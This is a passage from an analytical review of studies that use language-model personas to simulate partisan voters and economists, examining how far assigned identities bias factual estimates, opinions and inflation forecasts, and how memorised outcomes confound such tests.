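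To test whether an identity carries a bias, researchers have to name only the identity and let the model infer the rest. A model told only that it is a Republican has to connect the party with an unfavourable view of Obama's economic record, and then connect that view with a high estimate of unemployment. The added sentence supplies the first connection and strongly hints at the second. If a model then gives a higher number, it may just be following an instruction to view Obama's record unfavourably, and it might do the same if the prompt didn't mention a party.

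The published list also mistakenly repeats the Republican sentence about the military budget for the immigration question. If the runs used the list as printed, Republican agents were told that military spending was too low just before they estimated the number of Mexican immigrants.

If the runs included these sentences, the small bias is more surprising, because an identity and an explicit belief together produced at most a sixth of the human effect. If they didn't, the results are a fairer test of identity. Researchers could separate the effects of party and belief by running four versions: party only, belief only, both and neither. The difference between "party only" and "neither" would be the effect of identity alone.

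### Learning from other agents

Becker and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when people see each other's answers. The average error of the human groups, measured as a percentage of the true value, fell by 33 percentage points, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together, although one might expect groups of like-minded partisans to drift further from the truth. George Washington University reports a 35 percent improvement, but that figure uses a different measure, which compares the accuracy of individuals' beliefs before and after the exchange.

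Seeing the group's average estimate improves that average when the more accurate members revise their estimates less than the others do. Suppose three people estimate unemployment at 5, 6 and 13 percent, for an average of 8, when the true rate is 4.9. If each moves halfway to the average, their new estimates are 6.5, 7 and 10.5, and the average is still 8. But if only the person who answered 13 moves halfway, the average falls to about 7.2, which is closer to the true rate.

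Chuang and colleagues measured whether agents with larger initial errors revised their answers more. They adjusted for the distance between each agent's first answer and the average it was shown, since the least accurate agents tend to start furthest from that average. The agents' error fell only on questions where the less accurate agents revised more, as in human groups.

But the improvement was much smaller than among people. The error fell by 7.6 points in the best version, and with Vicuna it barely changed or grew. People may have had more room to improve. Their error fell by 54 points in the second half of the questionnaire, compared with 12 in the first. Step-by-step reasoning made the exchange less useful in all four comparisons. An agent that has just written out a justification for its answer might be less likely to change it, though the experiment didn't test this.

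### Training on partisan answers

Chuang and colleagues also tried to make GPT-3.5 partisan through training. They trained one copy on real Democrats' answers to the second half of the questionnaire and another on real Republicans' answers. They then tested both copies on the first half without giving them a persona. Partisan bias on that half rose from 2.2 to 17.9, close to the human figure of 17.7.

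This is the closest match to human bias in the study, but the evidence for it is weak. The first half has only two partisan questions. One asks for the unemployment rate at the end of Obama's presidency, while the training questions include the change in unemployment over that presidency. The trained models often mixed up the two, and as many as 85 percent of their estimates of the rate were negative, which is impossible. The researchers discarded impossible and extreme answers, which made up 30 percent of the models' answers to the test questions, compared with 9 percent of people's. The match to human bias on the unemployment question may therefore depend on a small share of the models' answers.

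On the questions used for training, the model's bias went from −26.7 to 28.5, compared with 43.8 for people. Even with those doubts, training on a few thousand human answers changed the model's estimates far more than giving it a biography did. Training is probably a better way to make a model reliably partisan than a persona prompt.

### No repeat with newer models

GPT-3.5 and Vicuna are several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Current models recall facts much better, which should reduce partisan bias on questions like these, but they are also better at staying in character, which could increase it. We therefore can't infer from the 2023 figures how large the bias is now, or whether it has grown or shrunk.

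Newer studies of simulated partisans measure other things. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tests whether personas reproduce partisans' false beliefs about the other side. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) is closer to economic estimates. The study surveyed real US households in three waves and used only the first to predict how gaps in consumer confidence between groups would change. Across 14 ways of dividing the population, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.93, and the predicted direction was right in 13.

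Without the three partisan divisions, the correlation falls to 0.77, so the simulation's success depended partly on getting party differences right. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted changes were the right size. It could be perfect even if every predicted change were twice as large as the real one. Consumer confidence also has no correct value, so the study can't show whether simulated partisans misjudge facts.

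### Inflation forecasts

A persona can influence a forecast more than it can influence the answer to a factual question, which the model may have stored. In *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*, Zarifhonarvar (2025) tested political personas in a small pilot on inflation forecasts, collecting 40 answers for each of five versions: no persona, a Republican, a Democrat, a Texan and a Californian. The agents forecast short-run and long-run inflation, both as single numbers and as probabilities assigned to ranges of inflation.

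The Republican persona consistently gave higher single-number forecasts than the others. When agents assigned probabilities instead, they spread them more evenly across the ranges and the personas differed less. The persona gap therefore depends partly on the question's format. Zarifhonarvar presents these results as plots, without average gaps or standard errors, so it's hard to compare the size of the persona gap with the gap between real partisans.

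The human benchmark in the pilot is also indirect. Zarifhonarvar compares the personas with Texans and Californians in the New York Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Expectations, using the states as stand-ins for the parties. But both states have millions of supporters of each party, and they differ in much besides politics. From January to September 2023, Texans expected inflation over the next year to average 9.5 percent in the mean response, compared with 5.4 percent for Californians. The medians were much closer, at 5.5 and 4.5 percent, which suggests that some very high answers produced most of the gap in the means.

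A larger problem is that the pilot never changes who is president. Zarifhonarvar describes Republican agents as predicting higher inflation when a Democrat is in office, but partisan bias also requires the gap to shrink or reverse under a Republican. Among real voters, it reversed around the 2024 election. A model that has only learned to associate Republicans with worries about inflation would match voters in 2023 but get the direction of the gap wrong in 2025. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) cites the study as showing that political personas induce realistic partisan bias, but 200 answers under a single president can't support that claim.

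Another of Zarifhonarvar's pilots has a proper default for comparison, although its personas are demographic rather than political. About 6,500 agents received the age, sex, marital status, education and income of real survey participants, and a similar number received no persona. These were the average answers, in percent:

| | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| Current inflation | 5.0 | 3.9 |
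| Inflation over the next year | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The first row is a factual estimate. The survey data behind the personas end in September 2023, when official US inflation was 3.7 percent. If that is the right benchmark, the default estimate was nearly correct and the personas raised it well above the true value. Real households also overestimate inflation, so the personas made the model's estimates more like those of survey respondents but less accurate.

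The main experiment suggests that giving agents relevant information can limit such effects. Zarifhonarvar gave 7,580 demographic personas to each of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and showed some agents the latest inflation figure and official projections. In six of the models, the standard deviation of these agents' inflation forecasts for the next year was 32 to 71 percent lower than in a control group that received no information. The six models' average forecasts were also closer together, ranging from 2.6 to 3.2 percent with the information and from 2.2 to 3.9 percent without it. The seventh model, DeepSeek-V3, gave a few absurdly high forecasts that distort its average.

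The forecasting model of Kay and colleagues would predict this, since forecasters rely less on their prior beliefs when the data are clearer. A party persona would presumably also matter less if the prompt included current figures, but the political pilot didn't test that.

Recall is a problem for inflation forecasts too. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England paper that also uses demographic personas, addresses this by using a model whose training data end before the surge in inflation. Researchers could test party personas by asking such a model about the surge and stating in the prompt which party holds the presidency.

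### Motivated reasoning without a persona

A persona's partisan answers might come from its assigned identity, or from a general tendency of language models toward motivated reasoning, in which people reason to defend what they already believe or want. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in ten models without personas. They measured opinions and ratings of arguments rather than factual estimates, but theirs is the closest available test.

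They repeated four experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one, participants read about a 2007 energy law and which politicians supported it. Those told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation shifted their opinions towards their party's position. Telling others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law made no difference. The other experiments varied how divided the parties were over an issue, how strong the arguments were, or whether a warning accompanied politicised claims about science. Their topics included fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

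Pate and colleagues gave each model the same texts and questions, and collected at least 44 answers for every condition. They then checked whether the conditions that raised support among people also raised it in the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. No model had a strong positive correlation with people in any experiment. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and only three of the 22 correlations were statistically significant.

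Ten models in four experiments should have produced 40 correlations. The researchers dropped a model from an experiment if it failed to answer more than 10% of the time in any condition, which removed almost half of the correlations. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B remained in all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was dropped from every one. The evidence therefore comes mostly from a few small models. Each experiment also had only 12 to 26 conditions, too few to rule out a moderate similarity. For example, GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 in the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes wasn't significant.

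It's also unclear what motivated reasoning would look like in a model without a party. Asking people to justify their party affiliation can only pull them towards a party if they have one. Where the original studies reported results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left. But a model can lean left on policy without any party loyalty for the prompt to activate.

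A fairer test would assign the party first and then add the motivational cue. Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions for some models in the fracking and nanotubes experiment, and the results supported their main finding. They also cite Dash and colleagues (2025), who found that personas with traits such as political affiliation biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. If both results hold up, the assigned identity contributes more to partisan answers than the motivational cue does, and a model without a persona won't become partisan just because the prompt mentions a dispute between the parties.

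## Whether simulated partisans exaggerate real divisions

On factual questions, the detailed personas in Chuang and colleagues' experiment showed at most a sixth of the partisan bias of real people. But studies of political opinions mostly find that simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree more than real ones do, and that members of each simulated party agree with each other too much. These studies show how a simulation can misrepresent the people it imitates, but they can't show whether a persona makes a model less accurate, because opinions have no correct answer.

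### Two measures of exaggeration

The gap ratio compares the distance between the simulated parties with the distance between the real ones:

gap ratio = (simulated Democrats' average − simulated Republicans' average) / (real Democrats' average − real Republicans' average).

A ratio of 1 means the simulated gap between the parties is as wide as the real one, 2 means it is twice as wide, and a negative ratio means the simulated parties differ in the opposite direction from the real ones.

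The gap ratio ignores disagreement within a party. A second measure, party's share of the variation, takes it into account. For two parties of equal size whose averages are G apart, and whose members have a standard deviation of s around their own party's average,

party's share = (G/2)² / ((G/2)² + s²).

Suppose real Democrats put the chance of higher unemployment at 60 percent on average and real Republicans at 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each party. Party then accounts for 25/425, or about 6 percent, of the variance. If a simulation matches both averages but has a standard deviation of only 5 points in each party, the gap ratio is 1, but party accounts for 25/50, or 50 percent, of the variance.

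The difference matters when comparing individuals. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen real Republican is more pessimistic than a randomly chosen real Democrat more than a third of the time. In the simulation, this happens only 8 percent of the time.

### How much party explains

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, calculated both measures for three models. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys, on topics such as climate policy, abortion and federal spending. The table shows the results without any correction, as multiples of the human value:

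| Model | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Party's share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.4–1.8 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.6–1.8 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.2–4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

The same comparison between two separate samples of real respondents gave 1.01 to 1.20 for party's share, so sampling error explains little of this.

GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that the researchers ran in October 2026, did worst on every measure. The researchers gave it only one of the three surveys, but the other two models did better on that survey too. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, while the others answered them one at a time. Having its earlier answers available may have made its responses more consistent. Still, these results don't suggest that newer models have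 solved the problem.

Models can exaggerate differences between people even when the persona doesn't name a party. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from 14,000 real Europeans, using their country, living conditions and personal values but not their party. These details explained 19 percent of the variance in the real people's answers. The variance they explained in the models' answers was much larger, equal to 47 percent of the real respondents' total variance for GPT-5-mini and 62 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again didn't reproduce the variation that the details left unexplained among real people, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large.

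Studies of other groupings find the same uniformity. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares answers about abortion from real demographic subgroups with answers simulated by GPT-4 and Llama 405B. More than 95 percent of members gave the same answer in 40 percent of the real subgroups and 80 percent of the simulated ones.

But simulated answers can lose variety without dividing along party lines. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave eight models personas with 26 attributes, and political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in answers to moral questions. Party probably matters less when it is one detail among many and the question isn't openly political.

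### Giving simulated people their own views

The usual remedies for exaggeration are to make the model's word choice more random, tell it to avoid stereotypes, or write each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these mostly work by making each persona less consistent. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides on an issue in 8 percent of cases. With these remedies, Qwen's personas switched in 15 to 18 percent of cases, so a researcher would see changes of opinion that never happened.

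Their own remedy gives each persona lasting differences from its party. It has four steps:

1. The program draws a level of political engagement, the importance of six values, such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to the persona's party. One Democrat might be "somewhat more conservative" than similar people on climate policy. Less engaged personas depart from their party more often, as real voters do.
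2. The model answers each question as that person, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each option.
3. They sharpen these probabilities, so that the persona gives nearly the same answer each time.
4. They adjust the results to match published survey totals, either for the whole population or for each party.

With this method, Qwen's personas switched sides in 7 percent of cases, close to the human rate. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as strongly correlated as in the human data, compared with 1.73 times for uncorrected profiles.

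The results don't show that a model can work out the right party gap by itself. When the researchers adjusted to each party's totals, the adjustment itself guaranteed the right gap. When they adjusted only to the whole population's totals, the gap ratio fell to between 0.65 and 0.83 in two of the surveys, so the method overcorrected, making the gap too small. With GPT-6.1-Sol and adjustment to each party's totals, a simple reminder that real people hold mixed views produced more realistic correlations than the new method did.

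Bang and colleagues also tested reactions to news. Articles that framed an issue in a particular way moved real people's views by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved Qwen's plain personas by 0.64. With the new method, the effect was still at least 0.39. Personas that read news before making a forecast might overreact in the same way.

### Long backstories and beliefs about the other party

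Real partisans exaggerate the divisions between them too. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered questions about the environment on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats averaged 4.15 and Republicans 3.73, but Democrats guessed that Republicans would average only 2.16, which implied a gap nearly five times as wide as the real one. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, which was much closer to the actual average.

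A model trained on what people write about their opponents could learn this distorted picture and reproduce it when playing a Republican. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* tests whether a persona answers as a member of the group would or as outsiders imagine a member would. Its questions are about what partisans think of each other, a topic on which these two answers are likely to differ.

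The researchers generated backstories with base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. They think this training makes answers more uniform. For each backstory, a model answered up to ten open questions from an oral history project, with its earlier answers included each time. A second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or contained stray text such as computer code. Stories that used all ten questions averaged about 2,100 words. The researchers then had the model fill in a demographic questionnaire for each of about 41,000 characters and matched characters to real survey respondents.

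They compared these backstories with short profiles that listed the same kinds of demographic facts. They measured the gap itself and Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the gap by the standard deviation within the groups. They also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the real one.

One survey measured hostility, or how much better partisans rate their own party than their opponents rate it. This table shows the simulated results as percentages of the human values. The ranges cover both parties and, in the first two rows, five base models:

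| Method | Hostility gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Short profiles | 3–42 | 2–36 |
| Long backstories | 43–82 | 37–69 |
| Generative Agent | 77–93 | 164–166 |

Short profiles greatly *understated* hostility here, and long backstories recovered much of it but not all. Generative Agent, a method in which the chat model GPT-4o reasons from "expert" summaries of a backstory, overstated effect sizes by more than half. Its gaps were slightly too small, so the excess must come from too little variation in its answers. Dividing the gap by the effect size gives a standard deviation about half the human one.

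Generative Agent overstated effect sizes even more in a second survey, on whether each party would subvert democracy to win. In a third, on partisans' beliefs about how hostile their opponents are, it got the direction wrong for Democrats. The human gap for Republicans in that survey was 1.2 points. Short profiles produced gaps from −1.5 to 4.5, depending on the model and wording. With long backstories, four of the five models produced gaps between 1.0 and 1.3, and the fifth produced 2.7.

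The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 87 percent in Wasserstein distance, but the largest improvement in its main results is about 81 percent, relative to the weakest short profile. On the hostility survey, the average improvement over the best short profile for each model and party was about 25 percent.

Bang and colleagues had less success with shorter backstories on chat-trained models. For Gemma on one survey, the gap ratio was 0.48, 1.52 or 1.91 depending on the kind of backstory, compared with 1.48 for a plain profile. Backstories therefore don't reliably reduce exaggeration, because their effect depends on how researchers write them and which model they use.

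A model can also match the distribution of answers without matching individuals' answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) used the third survey to test six models, including GPT-5.4. Within each party, the correlation between simulated and real answers never exceeded 0.26.

Interviews with real people help more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them. In the paper's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to other questions. Given only demographic facts, it was right 60.4 percent of the time, barely better than the 59.3 percent scored by always choosing the most common answer. With the interviews and surveys, it was right 72.8 percent of the time. The participants repeated their own answers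 79.5 percent of the time two weeks later. With only demographic facts, the model's answers also varied less than real people's and were more closely tied to ideology. The interviews and surveys removed 57 percent of the first difference and 60 percent of the second.

### Model size and political direction

Larger models generally follow political personas more strongly. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 personas. The test places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the personas moved the three largest models about 7 points towards authoritarianism and the four smallest 1.4 to 3.7 points.

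The label "left-libertarian" had weaker effects. It moved the largest models about 2 points on the social scale and 1 to 2 points to the left on the economic one. Most models already lean left and libertarian without a label, so they have further to move in the other direction. Three of the four small models instead moved to the right on economics, possibly because "libertarian" usually implies support for free markets in American English.

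In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, did not follow its persona. Half of its answers pointed in the assigned direction, as expected by chance. When the 27-billion version was given a left-libertarian persona, 84 percent of its economic answers were left-wing. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) likewise found that Qwen's 7-billion model stayed closer to its default answers than larger versions did. Even capable models may follow only part of a persona. When seven models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* were asked to be left-wing and authoritarian, they gave left-wing answers on 74 percent of economic statements but authoritarian answers on only 48 percent of social ones.

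None of these three studies compares the size of the shifts with differences between real people, so a larger shift could mean either a more faithful persona or a more exaggerated one.

A right-leaning persona also had the larger effect in Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues' *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026). Six small models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine that used slogans, insults or appeals to fear. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.1 as a typical user, 2.4 as a left-leaning one and 3.4 as a right-leaning one. With news articles, the two partisan personas were only half a point apart. The asymmetry therefore depends on the material, and the study had no human ratings to show whether it is realistic.

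### From opinions to estimates

This exaggeration may not carry over to factual estimates, mainly because models know many of the answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), most of the people one model simulated gave exactly correct answers to all ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. The small bias of Chuang and colleagues' detailed personas is another reason to doubt that it carries over. But their models were much older than the ones Bang and colleagues tested, and their bias measure compares only party averages, so it doesn't show whether answers varied too little within each party.

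Some exaggerated answers, however, are factual estimates. What Republicans think about the environment and how many Democrats a person knows can both be measured. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) found that two Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B overestimated how much contact Democratic voters have with Democrats and underestimated how much Republican voters have. The larger models made much the same error. A model can't look up such a figure for an individual, so it has to rely on what it associates with each party.

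Forecasts fall in between, since the model can recall the past but not the outcome. The simulation of US households in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* missed the official confidence index by 2.9 points on average, compared with 3.5 for a model that forecast the index directly. This is encouraging, but the simulation could still exaggerate partisan differences, because Democrats who are too gloomy and Republicans who are too cheerful can cancel out in the overall index.

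Exaggeration is therefore most likely when a question sounds political and the model has little relevant data, and least likely when the model can recall the figure. No study here has measured how much of the variation in simulated forecasts party explains. Koh and colleagues found that party explains at most 10 percent of the variation in real households' forecasts for the national economy, which could serve as a benchmark. If party explained 30 percent among simulated households, the simulation would exaggerate the division even if both party averages were right.

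## Expert and biographical personas in forecasting

Developers who want good forecasts are more likely to assign a model a profession than a political party, as Metaculus does in its standard bot prompt. The results of two studies of economist personas seem to conflict on whether this changes the forecasts. Iadisernia and Camassa gave GPT-4o short biographies of 2,368 economic experts and got almost the same forecasts from all of them. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compared two economist personas, one old and one young, and their inflation forecasts for 2021 differed by up to 1.7 percentage points.

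### Thousands of economists, one forecast

Iadisernia and Camassa simulated the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which nearly 60 experts per quarter forecast euro area inflation, growth and unemployment. The simulation covered the 50 rounds from early 2013 to mid-2025. Each persona answered once per round. For comparison, GPT-4o also answered 100 times per round with no biography in the prompt.

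The biographies did not measurably affect accuracy. Typical errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.31). GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human panel. Up to 2023, for example, its forecasts of the next year's inflation missed by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.00 for the human forecasts.

The personas also barely disagreed with each other. This table shows the standard deviation of the forecasts in a typical round, in percentage points:

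| Forecast | Personas, this year | People, this year | Personas, long term | People, long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| GDP growth | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The prompt asked for figures with one decimal place. The standard deviation would be 0.03 if nine personas in ten answered 2.1 percent and the tenth answered 2.2. Some of even this small variation probably comes from the model's random choice of words, which can't be separated from the effect of the personas with only one answer per persona.

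People disagree more about the distant future than about the current year, whereas the personas do the opposite. Today's data contain little information about unemployment in five years, so under Kay and colleagues' model, different priors should show up most clearly in the long-term forecasts. The personas nearly agree on those forecasts, which suggests that the biographies didn't give GPT-4o different priors.

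The way Iadisernia and Camassa chose the biographies may explain this. They started from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of experts. They kept those that used the vocabulary of monetary policy, then removed near-duplicates and any that named a real person. A smaller model then rejected biographies that had no connection to the euro area, covered monetary policy only superficially, or expressed an opinion, including through phrases such as "skeptical of" and "optimistic about".

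The remaining biographies describe what someone studies. One describes a financial economist interested in how closely the euro area's business cycle follows that of the United States. A reader couldn't tell from that description whether the economist expects inflation of 1.8 or 2.4 percent.

Every prompt also contained the central bank's latest press release and current economic figures. This shared information probably made the answers more similar, as with Zarifhonarvar's inflation forecasts.

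### An economist who remembers the 1970s

US inflation in 2021 surprised almost everyone, reaching 6.93 percent as an average of annualised monthly rates. Stevanović uses language models to simulate economists who had worked through the inflation of the 1970s, and asks whether they would have foreseen the inflation of 2021.

He wrote three prompts. The "experienced" persona is a senior economist who has worked since the early 1970s. The "young" persona started in the mid-2000s and has known only low inflation and the 2008 financial crisis. For the neutral prompt, he wrote only "You are an economist". In all three, he told the model that it knew nothing about later events, gave it the same file of economic data and asked for a forecast for each month of 2021, with reasons. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT each answered every prompt five times, using the data available in January, April, July and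 October 2021.

The table shows the average forecast for all of 2021, in percent, for three of those dates. The last column is recalculated from the published figures.

| Data from | Experienced | Young | Gap | Months still to forecast | Gap per forecast month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 12 | 1.5 |
| April | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 9 | 2.3 |
| October | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 | 3 | 1.5 |

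The experienced persona forecast higher inflation at every date and came closer to the actual rate. The neutral prompt's forecasts always fell between those of the two personas. Claude and ChatGPT gave similar results, with January gaps of 1.56 and 1.35 points.

The gap between the two personas' forecasts narrowed over the year, mostly because fewer months were left to forecast. Stevanović stresses the narrowing and takes it as a sign of learning, since young economists have less experience to outweigh and should revise their views faster. But by October, the data file already contained inflation for January to September, so the personas could disagree only about the last three months. For those months, the experienced persona forecast 5.9, 5.5 and 5.2 percent, and the young one forecast 4.6, 3.9 and 3.5 percent. They differed by about 1.5 points per forecast month, as much as in January,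 and averaging that difference over all twelve months gives the published gap of 0.38.

The size of the gap is realistic, at least for ordinary people. In the New York Federal Reserve's household survey, respondents over 60 expected 4 percent inflation in February 2021, and those under 40 expected 3 percent. The difference peaked at nearly 2 percentage points in mid-2021 and closed slowly during 2022 and 2023. No comparable survey groups professional forecasters by age, so it is unknown whether the personas resemble real economists.

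### Subtracting foreknowledge

Both models had learned in training what happened to inflation in 2021, and telling a model that it knows nothing about later events doesn't erase that knowledge. Stevanović's solution is to ignore the level of the forecasts and look only at the difference between the personas. Each persona's average answer is the forecast it would give without foreknowledge, plus whatever foreknowledge adds:

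answer = own forecast + leak.

Subtracting the young persona's answer from the experienced persona's gives

gap in answers = gap in own forecasts + (experienced leak − young leak).

If the two leaks are equal, the last term is zero and foreknowledge does not affect the gap, however large the leaks are. Stevanović calls this assumption common training leakage. Both personas use the same model, data and instructions, and the biographies mention only events from before 2020, which supports the assumption.

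The assumption is stricter than it looks. Suppose a model half remembers the outcome, and its answer is a weighted average of its own forecast and the true figure:

answer = (1 − k) × own forecast + k × 6.93.

The leak is then k × (6.93 − own forecast), which is larger for the persona with the lower forecast, even though the model recalls equally well under both personas. The leak multiplies the gap between the personas' own forecasts by 1 − k. If k is one half, a gap of 2.9 points would appear as 1.45.

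Foreknowledge could also inflate the gap. Many articles written after 2021 compare that year's inflation with the oil shocks of the 1970s, so a prompt that mentions those shocks may lead the model to recall the outcome. Suppose that both personas would forecast 2.42 percent without foreknowledge, and that only the experienced persona's forecast is influenced by it. With k at just under a third, that forecast would be 3.87 percent, and recall would account for the entire January gap.

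Stevanović recognises this danger but gives three reasons to doubt it. First, the events in both biographies appear in countless texts unrelated to 2021, which is true but doesn't rule out the association. Second, the gap narrowed over the year, whereas a difference in recall would have stayed constant. That argument fails if the narrowing is mostly arithmetic. Third, the neutral prompt's forecast fell between those of the two personas. This shows that the young persona lowered the forecast and the experienced one raised it, but the model could still have recalled more under the experienced persona than under the other two prompts.

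A better check would use a period when the same fears proved wrong. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve created large amounts of money and inflation stayed low. If the experienced persona also forecast high inflation for 2011, memorized outcomes couldn't be the reason, because they would lower the forecast. Researchers could also use a model whose training data end before 2021, as in the Bank of England paper on inflation attitudes.

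### Identity or evidence

Besides an age, the experienced persona's prompt includes the 1973 oil embargo, the stagflation that followed and the recession-inducing policy that ended it. It presents these episodes as having shaped the economist's understanding of how supply shocks, loose monetary policy and inflation expectations interact. A later paragraph, which all three personas receive, describes the economy of January 2021 in terms of supply-chain disruptions and expansionary monetary policy, so the model needs to infer almost nothing about old economists to connect the two periods.

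The young persona's prompt is even more direct. It describes the economist's view of inflation as "anchored to the low-and-stable dynamics of the past two decades", which is close to an instruction to forecast low inflation.

Mentioning the embargo points the model to a particular part of history to compare with the present. In one sense this adds no evidence, because the model already has information about the embargo, and even the neutral prompt calls for knowledge of US economic history. Human forecasters also choose a historical comparison, and the choice matters a great deal.

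Another part of Stevanović's paper shows how much the choice of data period can change a forecast without any personas. He fitted a simple statistical model of inflation to data from 1960 to 2020, and it forecast 3.52 percent for 2021. The same model fitted only to 1973–1980 forecast 6.19 percent. The difference of 2.7 percentage points is larger than either persona gap in the table.

The models' explanations follow the same pattern. The experienced persona treated a 25 percent rise in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the young one dismissed it as noise because a similar expansion after 2008 had not raised prices. The experienced persona compared 2021 with 1972–1974, and the young one compared it with 2010–2012. These explanations are also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its numbers, but they are what one would expect if the prompts mainly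 supplied an earlier period to compare with 2021.

The experiment shows that a biography containing a relevant historical comparison and a point of view can move a forecast by more than a point. It doesn't show how much an identity alone would move the forecast. A follow-up could test this by giving one economist persona only a career that began in 1972, and separately adding a sentence about the oil embargo to the neutral prompt. If the sentence moved the forecast and the career didn't, the persona would be working as a hint about which evidence to use.

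The choice of year also affects which persona is more accurate. The experienced persona did better because 2021 turned out to resemble the 1970s, and Stevanović chose that year knowing that it had. In 2011, the young economist would have done better. The experiment therefore provides only one observation about which persona forecasts better in general.

### Why the two results differ

The clearest difference is that Stevanović's biographies include the economist's views on inflation, while Iadisernia and Camassa removed every biography that expressed a view. Their result therefore applies to expertise without opinions, and doesn't show that GPT-4o would ignore a persona with a strong opinion. This would be easy to check by running the biographies that failed only the neutrality test.

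The form of the answer may also affect how much a persona changes a forecast. Iadisernia and Camassa asked only for a row of figures, while Stevanović also asked for reasons, and reasoning in persona could lead the model to a different number.

The periods also differ. In early 2021, sensible people could read the same data in very different ways. Most of the 50 European rounds took place in calmer times, when personas had fewer defensible answers to choose between. Calmer times can't be the whole explanation, though, because the European rounds include 2021 and 2022, and even in a typical round people disagreed far more than the personas did.

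Memorized outcomes probably aren't the main reason the personas agreed. If GPT-4o had recited the outcomes for the years before its training data end, the personas would have agreed on the correct answers. Instead, their forecasts of the next year's inflation were off by 0.95 percentage points on average, which shows that the model was mostly forecasting.

These results are compatible because a model's forecasts change little when it is told only that it is an economist, but a lot when it is also told how that economist sees inflation. The same distinction arose with Chuang and colleagues' partisan agents, whose prompt template included a belief as well as a party.

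### Personas of real forecasters

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, seem to disagree with Iadisernia and Camassa more directly. They modelled their personas on real participants in the US version of the survey, using details collected by hand from sources such as LinkedIn. The prompt gives the forecaster's name, university, degree, job title, employer, location and country of origin. It also includes the economic data available at the time and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.

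With all of this in the prompt, GPT-4o mini often beat the human panel from 1999 to 2023, especially at longer horizons. Hansen and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time. Errors rose slightly without the personal details and significantly without the current data, and accuracy fell drastically without the panel's earlier forecasts. Horton, summarizing the paper, calls the loss from removing the personal details modest and attributes most of the performance to the information in the prompt.

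Iadisernia and Camassa see a partial conflict with their own finding, but a slight loss and no measurable loss are similar results. The remaining difference might come from the personas. Iadisernia and Camassa deleted every biography that mentioned a real person, while Hansen and colleagues put real names into the prompt. Many professional forecasters publish their views and give interviews, so a name and an employer could lead the model to what that person or bank actually said. The effect would then again come from information rather than identity. Nobody seems to have tested this by swapping the names.

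The gain is also surprising given Hansen and colleagues' own reasoning. They treat a human forecast as the best possible forecast plus a personal bias, and include the personal details so that the model can reproduce the bias. That should make simulated forecasters more like the real ones, but there is no obvious reason why it should make them more accurate.

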